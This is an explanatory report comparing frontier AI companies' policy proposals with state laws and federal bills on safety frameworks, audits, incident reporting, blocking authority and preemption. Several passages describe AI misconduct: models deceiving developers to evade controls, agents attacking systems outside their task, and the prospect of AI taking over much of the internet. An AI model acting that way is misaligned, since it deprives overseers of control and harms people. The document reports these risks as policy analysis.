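# What AI companies' public policy proposals include and leave out

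## The companies, their policy documents and the laws they respond to

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them publish policy proposals, which set out the laws or regulations they want. In a proposal, a company may ask for obligations on itself, such as a duty to report accidents or pay for damage, as well as new public bodies or limits on what individual states can do. The US Congress has passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI, but California, New York and Illinois have each passed their own.

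A developer that proposes rules for its own industry knows the technology better than most legislators do, but it also has a financial interest in those rules. Readers can compare its proposal with a baseline, which is a list of obligations, and look for omissions, which are obligations the company never mentions. Statutes and pending bills make a good baseline because their drafters have already had to specify who must do what, and by when.

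### Five companies and their documents

Five companies have published enough policy proposals to compare. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, builds its own models, and Microsoft sells AI through its software and cloud business. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) covers the same five, chosen as the most vocal of the major developers.

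Amazon and xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, also build large models. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) lists both among the signers of the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise by technology companies to cover their own data centers' energy costs. The pledge does not address testing, audits or liability, so it cannot be compared with the other companies' positions on those subjects.

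Microsoft's *Governing AI*, from 2023, is the oldest of the main documents. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Microsoft wanted a new regulator to license powerful models before deployment and the data centers that train them. Meyer (2025) recalled in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that OpenAI was loudly calling for legislation in the same period.

By March 2025, the Trump administration had invited submissions to its AI Action Plan, and the companies' requests had changed. OpenAI now asked for a narrow, voluntary framework that would override state law. Google also wanted to override state law but accepted federal rules for specific applications, as long as developers were not held responsible for other people's misuse of their tools. Anthropic asked for a strong federal role in testing models for security risks. Meyer found that Microsoft had published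 only a blog post on chip exports and that Meta had not publicized a submission.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then published proposals for federal frameworks in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated 2 June, proposed mandatory tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models, but did not propose giving it the power to stop a release. Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* on 10 June, which included options for blocking dangerous models. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) came out on 25 June and suggested an industry-funded regulator under federal supervision.

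OpenAI's timing, at least, was deliberate. Khan (2026) reads OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* provision by provision, in a paper of the same name, and notes that the White House issued an executive order on frontier AI that week, that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman was meeting congressional leaders, and that two House members released a large draft bill.

Meta's document was the last to appear. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published "The Future is for Everyone" on 10 August 2026. The statement runs to 6,542 words by PPC Land's count and ends with four policy commitments. It is closer to a manifesto than to a legislative outline. Microsoft's paper is three years older than the rest, so where it omits a newer concern, its age may be the only reason.

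### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large developers to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how the company looks for catastrophic risks in its models and what it does about them. The three differ mostly in their deadlines and outside checks.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

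The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit, which no state had required before (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The governor signed it in July 2026, so OpenAI's June blueprint built on a bill that was not yet law.

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that transparency laws of this kind still leave developers to assess themselves. She is an interested party because she helped invent the licensed verifiers she would add. But she makes a fair point that a company can comply fully with a published framework whose standards are too low.

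### Preemption, liability and safe harbors

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, which is called preemption. Congress can write preemption into a statute, or courts can infer it when nobody could obey both laws at once or when Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left the states no room. Congress can instead set a floor, meaning minimum requirements that states may add to.

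An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, so the fight over state AI laws keeps returning to Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order meant to halt state-by-state regulation and prepare for federal preemption. As of May 2026, K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) judged that the order had still not been fully carried out.

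Supporters of preemption argue that the most serious risks cross state lines, that the federal government has the classified intelligence and weapons expertise needed to judge them, and that one set of rules costs less to follow than fifty. OpenAI makes this argument under the name "reverse federalism," in which states work out the rules, Congress adopts them nationally, and the national rules then replace the state versions.

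Objections to the trade are mostly about what would happen after it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, welcomed OpenAI's plan as a serious starting point but worried that federal officials might enforce the new law weakly or selectively. He also worried that if the law preempted "frontier risk" as a whole, states could still pass counterproductive AI laws but not the ones that matter most, and Congress might never return to the subject. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, propose a narrower bargain in which federal law would take over biological and cyber risks and leave consumer protection, privacy and injury suits to the states.

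Liability is legal responsibility to pay others for harm caused to them. It differs from a civil penalty, such as a fine that a developer may owe the government for missing a reporting deadline even if nobody was harmed. In the United States, most liability claims arise under state law, including court-made rules on negligence and defective products. A federal preemption clause broad enough to displace claims in state courts would therefore block injured people's lawsuits as well as state reporting rules.

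A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions, such as passing a certified audit. It gives companies a reason to meet the standard and some certainty about their liability once they have. But if the standard is bad, the people who get hurt bear the loss instead of the company. OpenAI rejects "blanket" safe harbors, which does not rule out a narrower one.

### The two federal texts

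Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. The draft is 269 pages long, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Two more members from each party joined them, Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. The draft covers catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, the workforce, education, research and international cooperation. It would also suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor all raised objections, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

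Its safety provisions rely on independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government licenses to examine the most powerful models. According to Hadfield in the Washington Examiner, CAISI would work with other federal agencies and outside experts to set the acceptable level of risk. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block the release.

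On 23 July the sponsors introduced one part of the draft separately as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Act sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who falls in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
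| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

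An auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, while a verifier judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The harm must also come about in one of a few listed ways, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or evading human control.

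The bill also gives the government blocking authority, the legal power to stop or reverse a model's release. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations could lead to prison.

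These orders would become the only way, even for the President, to restrict a frontier model on that ground. In a recent precedent, the government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off access to its Fable 5 model days after launch, citing national security. Beier and MacCarthy criticize the export-control powers behind that order as opaque and unconstrained. The new clause might not cover a similar order, since officials could justify one on grounds other than imminent catastrophe.

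The bill would make licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, which is stronger protection than most safe harbors offer. The only exception is for death or serious injury from willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Developers would get no comparable protection. States would keep their "generally applicable laws", a phrase that should cover ordinary negligence suits, although the bill does not name them.

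The FRONTIER Act would preempt state rules on disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting, which are the central subjects of the three state laws. States could not "adopt or enforce" any requirement that places "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether existing statutes are covered, though a ban on enforcement would make little sense if it spared them all. States would keep their power to protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI and set rules for state purchases, and state attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. The bill neither requires whistleblower protections nor lists them among the preempted subjects, so California's would probably survive.

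This preemption has no end date, unlike the three-year pause in the larger draft, and no delayed start. Large developers would have a year after enactment before their first federal framework was due, and during that year California might be unable to enforce its own framework requirement. Khan had warned of this kind of gap in OpenAI's blueprint, arguing that preemption is quick to enact while the testing methods meant to replace state law do not yet exist.

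Neither text is close to passage on the available record. Beier and MacCarthy still described the larger act as a discussion draft on 29 July 2026. The FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no later action as of early September. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

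### Four codes for comparing proposals

Once a reader has a baseline, they can give each obligation in each proposal one of four codes. *Specified in detail* applies when the proposal states who must act, what they must do, and a deadline, threshold or penalty that a drafter could use. Anthropic's proposal meets this test on incident reporting because it would give developers 15 days to tell a designated agency. *Named without detail* applies when the proposal endorses an obligation but leaves such matters open. OpenAI also wants incident reports, but its blueprint gives no deadline. The blueprint points to the state laws as a foundation, but their deadlines differ, with California allowing 15 days and New York 72 hours.

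The other two codes are *not mentioned*, for an obligation that a document passes over, and *opposed*, for one that it argues against. Neither gives a legislator any support, but Meta's statement shows why they should be separate. The statement makes no reference to external audits, Pielemeier and colleagues found, but it rejects the premise of government review before release. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) gives the argument that slowing American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead. Meta could endorse annual audits without contradicting the statement, but endorsing pre-release review would mean abandoning one of its main arguments. A single code for both would hide that difference and credit Meta with a position on audits that it has not taken.

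The codes also apply to particular documents, so they may miss positions a company states elsewhere. Pielemeier and colleagues used OpenAI's *Public Policy Agenda* and a July essay by its chief global affairs officer, and recorded the company as not addressing whether CAISI should be able to halt releases. OpenAI's June blueprint opposes that authority, describing CAISI's role as "not to approve or block deployments". A comparison that used only the agenda and the essay would report an omission where the company had taken a position.

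## What the proposals ask governments to require

OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic's framework and Google's paper, all from June 2026, overlap enough to compare one obligation at a time. The table applies the four codes to each, shortening "specified in detail" to "specified" and "named without detail" to "named". Preemption limits states and places no duty on developers, so its row describes each company's position in words. The table leaves out Meta's manifesto and Microsoft's 2023 plan because they are different kinds of document and do not fit the same rows.

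| Obligation | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Named: frameworks and transparency reports | Specified: framework, plus a risk report every six months | Specified: framework with tiered risk thresholds, at first for models above 10^26 operations |
| Testing before release | Named: CAISI evaluates the most capable models; threshold and time limit left open | Specified: developer tests for four risks and publishes results at release | Named: developer attests that it applied appropriate testing standards |
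| Independent evaluation | Specified: yearly compliance audit, plus periodic technical assessments | Specified: outside evaluator within six months of enactment, with a public review | Specified: yearly procedural audit, with a confidential report |
| Incident reporting | Named: no deadline | Specified: within 15 days | Named: no deadline |
| Security of model weights | Named: protection against hackers and insiders | Specified: full security program with regular break-in tests | Named: developer describes its practices in its framework |
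| Whistleblower protection | Named: no retaliation | Specified: no retaliation, anonymous channels, no contracts that forbid reporting | Not mentioned |
| Penalties | Named: "enforceable consequences" | Specified, except for the rate: fines that rise with revenue and repeat violations | Not mentioned |
| Blocking authority | Opposed | Specified, as a set of options | Not mentioned |
| Preemption of state law | Supports it for frontier safety | Accepts it only under a federal law at least as strong as its own framework | No explicit position |

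A few of these codes are borderline. OpenAI explains who would test a model, when, and what would follow, but a drafter would still have to decide which models count as the most capable and how long CAISI would have to test them. Anthropic lists the failures that would bring a fine and ties the amount to a company's global revenue, but gives no percentage.

### Which developers and which risks

Anthropic's proposal would cover only companies that develop models taking more than 10^25 computing operations to train. A company would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, but the financial test would exempt most start-ups and university laboratories.

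Google suggests a starting threshold of 10^26 operations but wants to replace it quickly. It objects that a count of operations covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. The new threshold would depend on whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also expects that a capability-based test may become necessary, because dangerous models may get cheaper to train. OpenAI gives no figure and leaves the thresholds to policymakers.

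All three companies' proposals cover cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI's and Anthropic's also cover loss of control, in which AI systems act outside their developers' control, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. OpenAI considers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, potentially the most consequential safety issue of the next decade. Google's proposed capability standard covers neither loss of control nor AI-driven research, so a model that was unusually good at evading oversight but mediocre at hacking and weapons science might not count as a frontier model under it.

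### What developers would publish, and who would check it

Under Anthropic's plan, a developer would publish a system card whenever it released a model that was materially more capable or less well protected than its earlier ones. The card would describe the model's tests, abilities and limits. Every six months, the developer would also publish a risk report covering all the models it offers to the public and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. Anthropic's standard for these reports is that an outsider who reads the public version should reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who has seen everything.

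An outside evaluator would then read the unredacted report, examine the developer's most capable models and question its staff. In a public review, the evaluator would say whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims and whether the redactions were justified. Because companies might pick the least demanding evaluator, Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. A common industry fund could pay them, so that no evaluator would depend on the company it was judging.

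The audits Google proposes would reveal much less to the public. Professional audit firms would check once a year whether a developer had followed its own framework, using a predefined set of documents. The developer could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalized the report, which would then go confidentially to the new regulator. Google says security findings could help attackers and audits could expose trade secrets. A company with a weak framework could still pass by following it. To address this, Google proposes moving to audits of the models themselves once technical standards exist.

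OpenAI proposes two outside checks. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to examine their compliance, much as Illinois will require from 2028. Developers above certain capability thresholds would also undergo periodic technical assessments by CAISI-certified organizations. These assessments would cover what a test at release can miss, such as powerful models used only inside the company and progress toward recursive self-improvement. The assessors would report to CAISI.

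### Who could stop a release

The mandatory testing OpenAI proposes would begin only after CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI would then evaluate each of the most capable models before its public release, looking at what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains, and would recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to make them and whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and its response. A developer that ignored a serious warning would therefore face bad publicity but would not be ordered to hold back the model.

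CAISI would also have a statutory time limit. If it missed the limit for lack of staff, hardware or anything else, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would protect companies from indefinite delays, but it would also let Congress undermine the testing requirement by underfunding CAISI. OpenAI asks for measures that would prevent this, including permanent legal status, adequate funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Its proposal would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have had no recognized safety evaluation, which gives developers with government customers a reason to wait for a late result.

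Anthropic offers several designs for blocking authority. In the main one, an agency would review a developer's published documents and the outside evaluation, looking for any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required documents or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

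The agency could seek fines or stop the developer from releasing more covered models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

Policymakers could then restrain the agency by requiring it to go to court for each remedy, with temporary orders available when a catastrophe seemed imminent. They could also forbid it to act on its own judgment of the risk. With both restraints, government scientists who thought a model dangerous could do nothing if the paperwork was in order and both the developer and the evaluator had found the risk acceptable. Without them, the agency could impose a ban directly. Anthropic adds that lawmakers might begin with a lighter version, so its support for blocking authority covers a wide range of possible laws.

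Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was firmer in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that accompanied the framework. He compared frontier models to airplanes and wanted regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with releases blocked or reversed if a model fell short of high safety standards.

Google calls its proposed industry-funded regulator a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. The main precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The FARO could pay market salaries, which would help it hire people who understand frontier models. Before releasing a materially new model, a developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its own framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk.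 Google does not say what would happen if the FARO doubted the attestation.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, calls enforcement the least developed part of proposals of this type, because they do not settle who checks compliance or what happens when a developer contests a decision. His criticism carries some weight because he favors this approach and proposed a version of it himself in April. He would have the body's own staff examine developers throughout an AI model's life and let the supervising agency suspend models after major violations.

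Thomas also wants independent members to outnumber industry members on the board, as they do at FINRA by 12 to 10. Google proposes a mix of both but gives no ratio. Thomas cites a July Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator and that the White House was reviewing the plan.

### Incidents, security and penalties

Anthropic's proposal would require developers to report four kinds of incident: theft or malicious alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model); harm from a catastrophic risk; a loss of control that injures or kills someone; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it would not count. Developers would have 15 days to report after discovering an incident, or facts that gave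 good reason to suspect one.

OpenAI's incident reporting proposal applies to incidents "involving deployed models", though its examples include unauthorized access to weights. A developer could read the quoted phrase as excluding an accident with a model that only its own staff use. Google supports incident reporting in general terms and would have each framework include a response plan.

Anthropic's proposal would require developers to secure their whole development environment, including training systems and the accounts of trusted partners. They would also have to test their defenses regularly and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they had found. OpenAI asks for unreleased model weights to be protected against outside hackers and disloyal employees.

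OpenAI and Anthropic would both protect employees who report safety concerns. Anthropic would also protect contractors and prohibit contracts that restrict such reports. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, includes protection for employees among the requirements for a federal law. For state laws, he lists only safety frameworks, incident reports and audits as essential, and suggests that legislators often add other provisions to win votes.

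Anthropic proposes letting the agency seek civil penalties when a developer fails to carry out an evaluation, publish a framework or report an incident. Developers would also have to certify every year that they had complied with their frameworks, and would face penalties for material misrepresentation. OpenAI wants companies that break the rules to face consequences but does not say what those consequences should be.

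### What would happen to state law

Under OpenAI's reverse federalism, federal law would preempt state laws only once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. Until then, Lehane wants more states to adopt the three elements he lists, which would create a national standard in practice. He wants states to leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

Anthropic would attach far more conditions to overriding state law. A federal law would have to match or exceed the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. It could displace state rules only on the specific functions it took over, such as testing for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators. Injured people could still sue under state law, and complying with the federal rules would not by itself be a defense for a developer. OpenAI's blueprint would probably fail the first condition because it rules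 out the blocking power that Anthropic considers necessary.

Google argues that the federal government should lead on matters of national security and says it has supported some state initiatives. It asked outright for preemption in March 2025 but does not do so in this proposal.

### Amodei's proposal to slow development

By September 2026, Amodei had concluded that the June framework was not enough, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that slowing down now to gain an extra year or two would give researchers time to study models that actually deceive and cheat. Slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, in his view, because the models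 were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers.

His plan had three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check how the company trains its models as well as the finished models. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors.

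On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which names five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Under these principles, as Stanton (2026) describes them in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, a developer would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or started using one internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release, through a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

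This is a large change from June, when Anthropic's proposed bans applied to models that a developer had deployed or wanted to deploy. It would matter most for a company that kept its strongest model private and used it to build the next one. Amodei's suggested speed limit addresses the same case by barring a developer, for a set period, from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic now waits 14 days voluntarily. Amodei also wants a law to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. This is the most ambitious of the five ideas and the hardest to draft, because legislators would need an agreed measure of capability before they could limit its growth.

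*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favorably to the September essay. Karpf questioned whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to go public. A leading company can benefit from a limit that also slows its competitors. Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. He also wants the rules to be mandatory, since one careless company could endanger everyone, and he wrote that nobody should treat self-regulation as a complete solution.

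OpenAI's blueprint is closer to Amodei's position on the pace of AI development than its stance on blocking would suggest. It accepts that the pace is a proper matter for public decision and would have CAISI supply the information for that decision, but it does not propose a limit.

### Meta's refusal and Microsoft's old licensing plan

Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* starts from a different fear, that a few institutions will control superintelligence instead of everyone having it. On that view, a government that must approve each release seems like part of the problem. Meta rejects review before release and would instead have companies give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training, as Pielemeier and colleagues report. Officials would learn about a model earlier than under OpenAI's plan, but companies would not have to wait for their findings before releasing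 it.

Meta plans a form of internal review in which an independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each release met them, Axios reported. But the board would get its authority from Meta, and the arrangement would place no duty on other developers.

In September 2026 Meta also accepted outside audits, a subject its manifesto leaves out. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta was one of six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Google, OpenAI and xAI also signed, and the audits include external ones. The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. While they remain voluntary, Meta's signature shows that it accepts external audits,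 but it hasn't asked Congress to require them.

Microsoft's 2023 licensing plan would have been the strictest of the proposals. It would have required developers to obtain licenses and give notice of large training runs. Operators of critical infrastructure would have needed "safety brakes" to disconnect an AI system that misbehaved. The plan would also have extended the identity checks that banks carry out by requiring companies to know their cloud, their customers and their content.

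Microsoft's present position is harder to establish because Pielemeier and colleagues cite no newer policy document from the company. They do quote its president, Brad Smith, criticizing the current patchwork as "regulation without transparent or complete rules". The remark suggests Microsoft still wants clearer law, but it does not show whether the company would support licensing today, so the 2023 plan is best read as evidence of what Microsoft found acceptable at the time.

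### Who would pay for the economic measures

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also proposed ways to deal with lost jobs and unequal gains from AI, but they often leave open who would pay. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its June proposals, introduces an Economic Policy Framework intended to prepare workers and spread the financial benefits of AI. Amodei's essay of the same name promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals, which could mean money to promote them or to carry them out.

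Amodei is most specific about the largest expense, income support. He writes that if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, governments might need to support the incomes of a significant part of the labor force. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could finance a universal basic income. The company taxes would presumably fall on AI developers, including Anthropic, while the capital gains tax would reach investors of every kind. He also mentions universal capital accounts but does not say who would pay for them.

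For the nearer term, Amodei suggests wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs, tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs, and grants for training. Tax breaks and grants normally come out of public budgets, and he does not propose a special charge on AI companies to cover them. He argues that society should accept the costs because productivity gains from AI will probably offset them. He also says AI companies should absorb any rise in electricity prices that their data centers cause, which Anthropic has pledged to do.

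OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers fellowships and grants of up to $100,000, plus up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models, to people who develop the paper's economic ideas further. OpenAI calls these ideas "early and exploratory". Its announcement does not specify who would pay for any resulting policies, and the grants are tiny compared with the cost of a national program.

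Google would rely mainly on public money. It asks the government to support training that people complete while earning a wage, and to provide funding that offsets the risk to employers. Google says that if evidence showed AI was raising unemployment, the federal government might need to strengthen unemployment insurance, broaden wage insurance and let workers keep their benefits when they change jobs. Google contributes its own training programs, including initiatives for more than 300,000 workers, but proposes no tax on AI developers.

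### The comparison by Pielemeier and colleagues

Pielemeier and colleagues published the broadest outside comparison of the five companies on 2 November 2026, as part of a project on public participation in AI governance. They collected each company's major policy statements and sorted the positions under three headings: the pace of development; development, deployment and disclosure; and collective action, which includes relations between states, the federal government and other countries. They also published their spreadsheet and called the work an initial compilation that they would update.

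The paper's main finding is that the most consequential disagreement is over whether to slow or stop frontier development. In its assessment, Anthropic's proposals are the most detailed on transparency and on keeping assessors independent. It also concludes that the companies' many proposals do not amount to clear rules, and it argues for governance grounded in human rights, with clearly assigned responsibility and liability. That preference affects what the paper examines, but readers can check its descriptions against the companies' own documents.

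The chart shows the broad differences well but is less reliable on individual provisions. It draws on three documents for Anthropic, two for OpenAI and one for each of the others, so a company may have more entries only because more of its writing was examined. OpenAI's two documents do not include the June blueprint. The chart describes Anthropic's 15-day deadline as applying to stolen weights, but the deadline covers all four kinds of incident in the framework. The chart also predates Amodei's November outline by four weeks, so it does not include his call for power over internal training.

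### Where the companies agree and where they split

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all support published safety frameworks, regular outside audits, incident reporting and protection for model weights. State laws already require much of this. A company that must meet those obligations anyway gives up little by endorsing them nationally, and may save money if one federal law replaces several state laws. The agreement is still useful to Congress, because the largest developers will find it hard to call these requirements unworkable.

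The companies disagree about how much the public should learn from an audit, how strong a federal law must be before it displaces state rules, and whether government should limit the pace of development. They differ most on what should happen if a tester concludes that a model is too dangerous and its developer disagrees. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer could release the model and publish its reasons. Under Anthropic's, an agency could impose a ban or ask a court for one, depending on which options Congress chose. Google leaves the outcome to the rules of a body that does not yet exist, and Meta would not require the developer to wait for the test before releasing the model.

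## What the proposals leave out or leave vague

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all published ideas for governing advanced AI, but none of them proposes that developers disclose what data they trained their models on. Whether this counts as an omission depends on which laws the proposals are compared with. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois deal with frameworks, incidents and audits instead, but a separate California statute, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data publicly.

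### Four baselines

The best way to check a proposal for vagueness is to compare it with existing laws and bills, but these are compromises. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers liable for catastrophic harms, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. SB 53, which California passed a year later, sets fines for breaking its rules but does not create that liability. A proposal that ignores liability therefore looks incomplete when compared with SB 1047 but not with SB 53.

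EU law covers more ground. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, while Meta refused. Cost is a weak excuse for a signatory to leave one of the Code's obligations out of its requests to Congress, because the company has already agreed to bear that cost in Europe. But the AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so comparing a proposal with the Act won't reveal missing limits on those systems.

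Rivals' proposals show what a company with similar technology considers workable, but they can't reveal an obligation that every company would rather avoid. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all wanted national rules for a small class of very capable models, and that none wanted a broad crackdown. Comparing the three companies' proposals will therefore show disagreements about those models and very little about anything else.

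OpenAI's proposals for incident reporting have become narrower. *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, from April 2026, proposed a system for telling the authorities about "AI failures, misuse, and near-misses". Two months later, OpenAI's blueprint asked for reports only of "critical safety incidents". It left out near-misses, which can expose a weakness before anyone gets hurt.

Microsoft has come closer than OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta to endorsing disclosure of information about training data. Smith (2023), the company's president, told a Senate subcommittee that a framework by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley was "a strong and positive step". The framework included such disclosure, along with licensing and private lawsuits against AI companies, though Smith's praise doesn't necessarily mean that Microsoft backs every clause.

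Advocacy groups also publish lists, and these can look more neutral than they are. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sets out six minimum conditions for a federal law. It would let federal law displace state law only narrowly, and would not let compliance create "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability". Anthropic's framework, which was published earlier, contains the same phrase and several neighboring sentences in almost the same words. Anyone who used ARI's conditions on preemption as a baseline would therefore be judging Anthropic's framework partly against its own text.

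PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in Meta's manifesto and none of "advertising", the business that pays for Meta's AI. The omission reveals something about the company, but a missing word does not by itself show that Meta left out an obligation.

### Ten obligations, checked company by company

The table applies the four codes to OpenAI's June blueprint, Anthropic's June framework, Google's June paper and Meta's August manifesto. Where specific wording decides a code, the table quotes it. Microsoft has no recent document to compare.

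| Obligation | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation of victims | Named: "accountability for severe harms" | Named: compliance gives no "immunity" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Right for individuals to sue | Not mentioned | Named: keeps "state statutory or common-law claims" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Penalty amounts | Named: "enforceable consequences" | Named: "scale with global annual revenue" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
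| Published audit reports | Not mentioned for the yearly audit | Specified: evaluator "should publish a review" | Opposed: "submitted confidentially to the FARO" | Not mentioned |
| Limits on who pays the evaluator | Not mentioned: developers "retain" their auditors | Named: "pooled funding" | Not mentioned: developers "contract with" auditors | Not mentioned |
| Rules for models used only inside the company | Named: assessments cover "highly capable internal deployments" | Specified: risk reports cover "substantially riskier" internal models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned as a rule: warns of labs "keeping them for themselves" |
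| Loss of control as a covered risk | Named: "loss of control, misalignment" | Specified: one of four "Enumerated Risks" | Not mentioned | Named: labs should "observe its objectives" |
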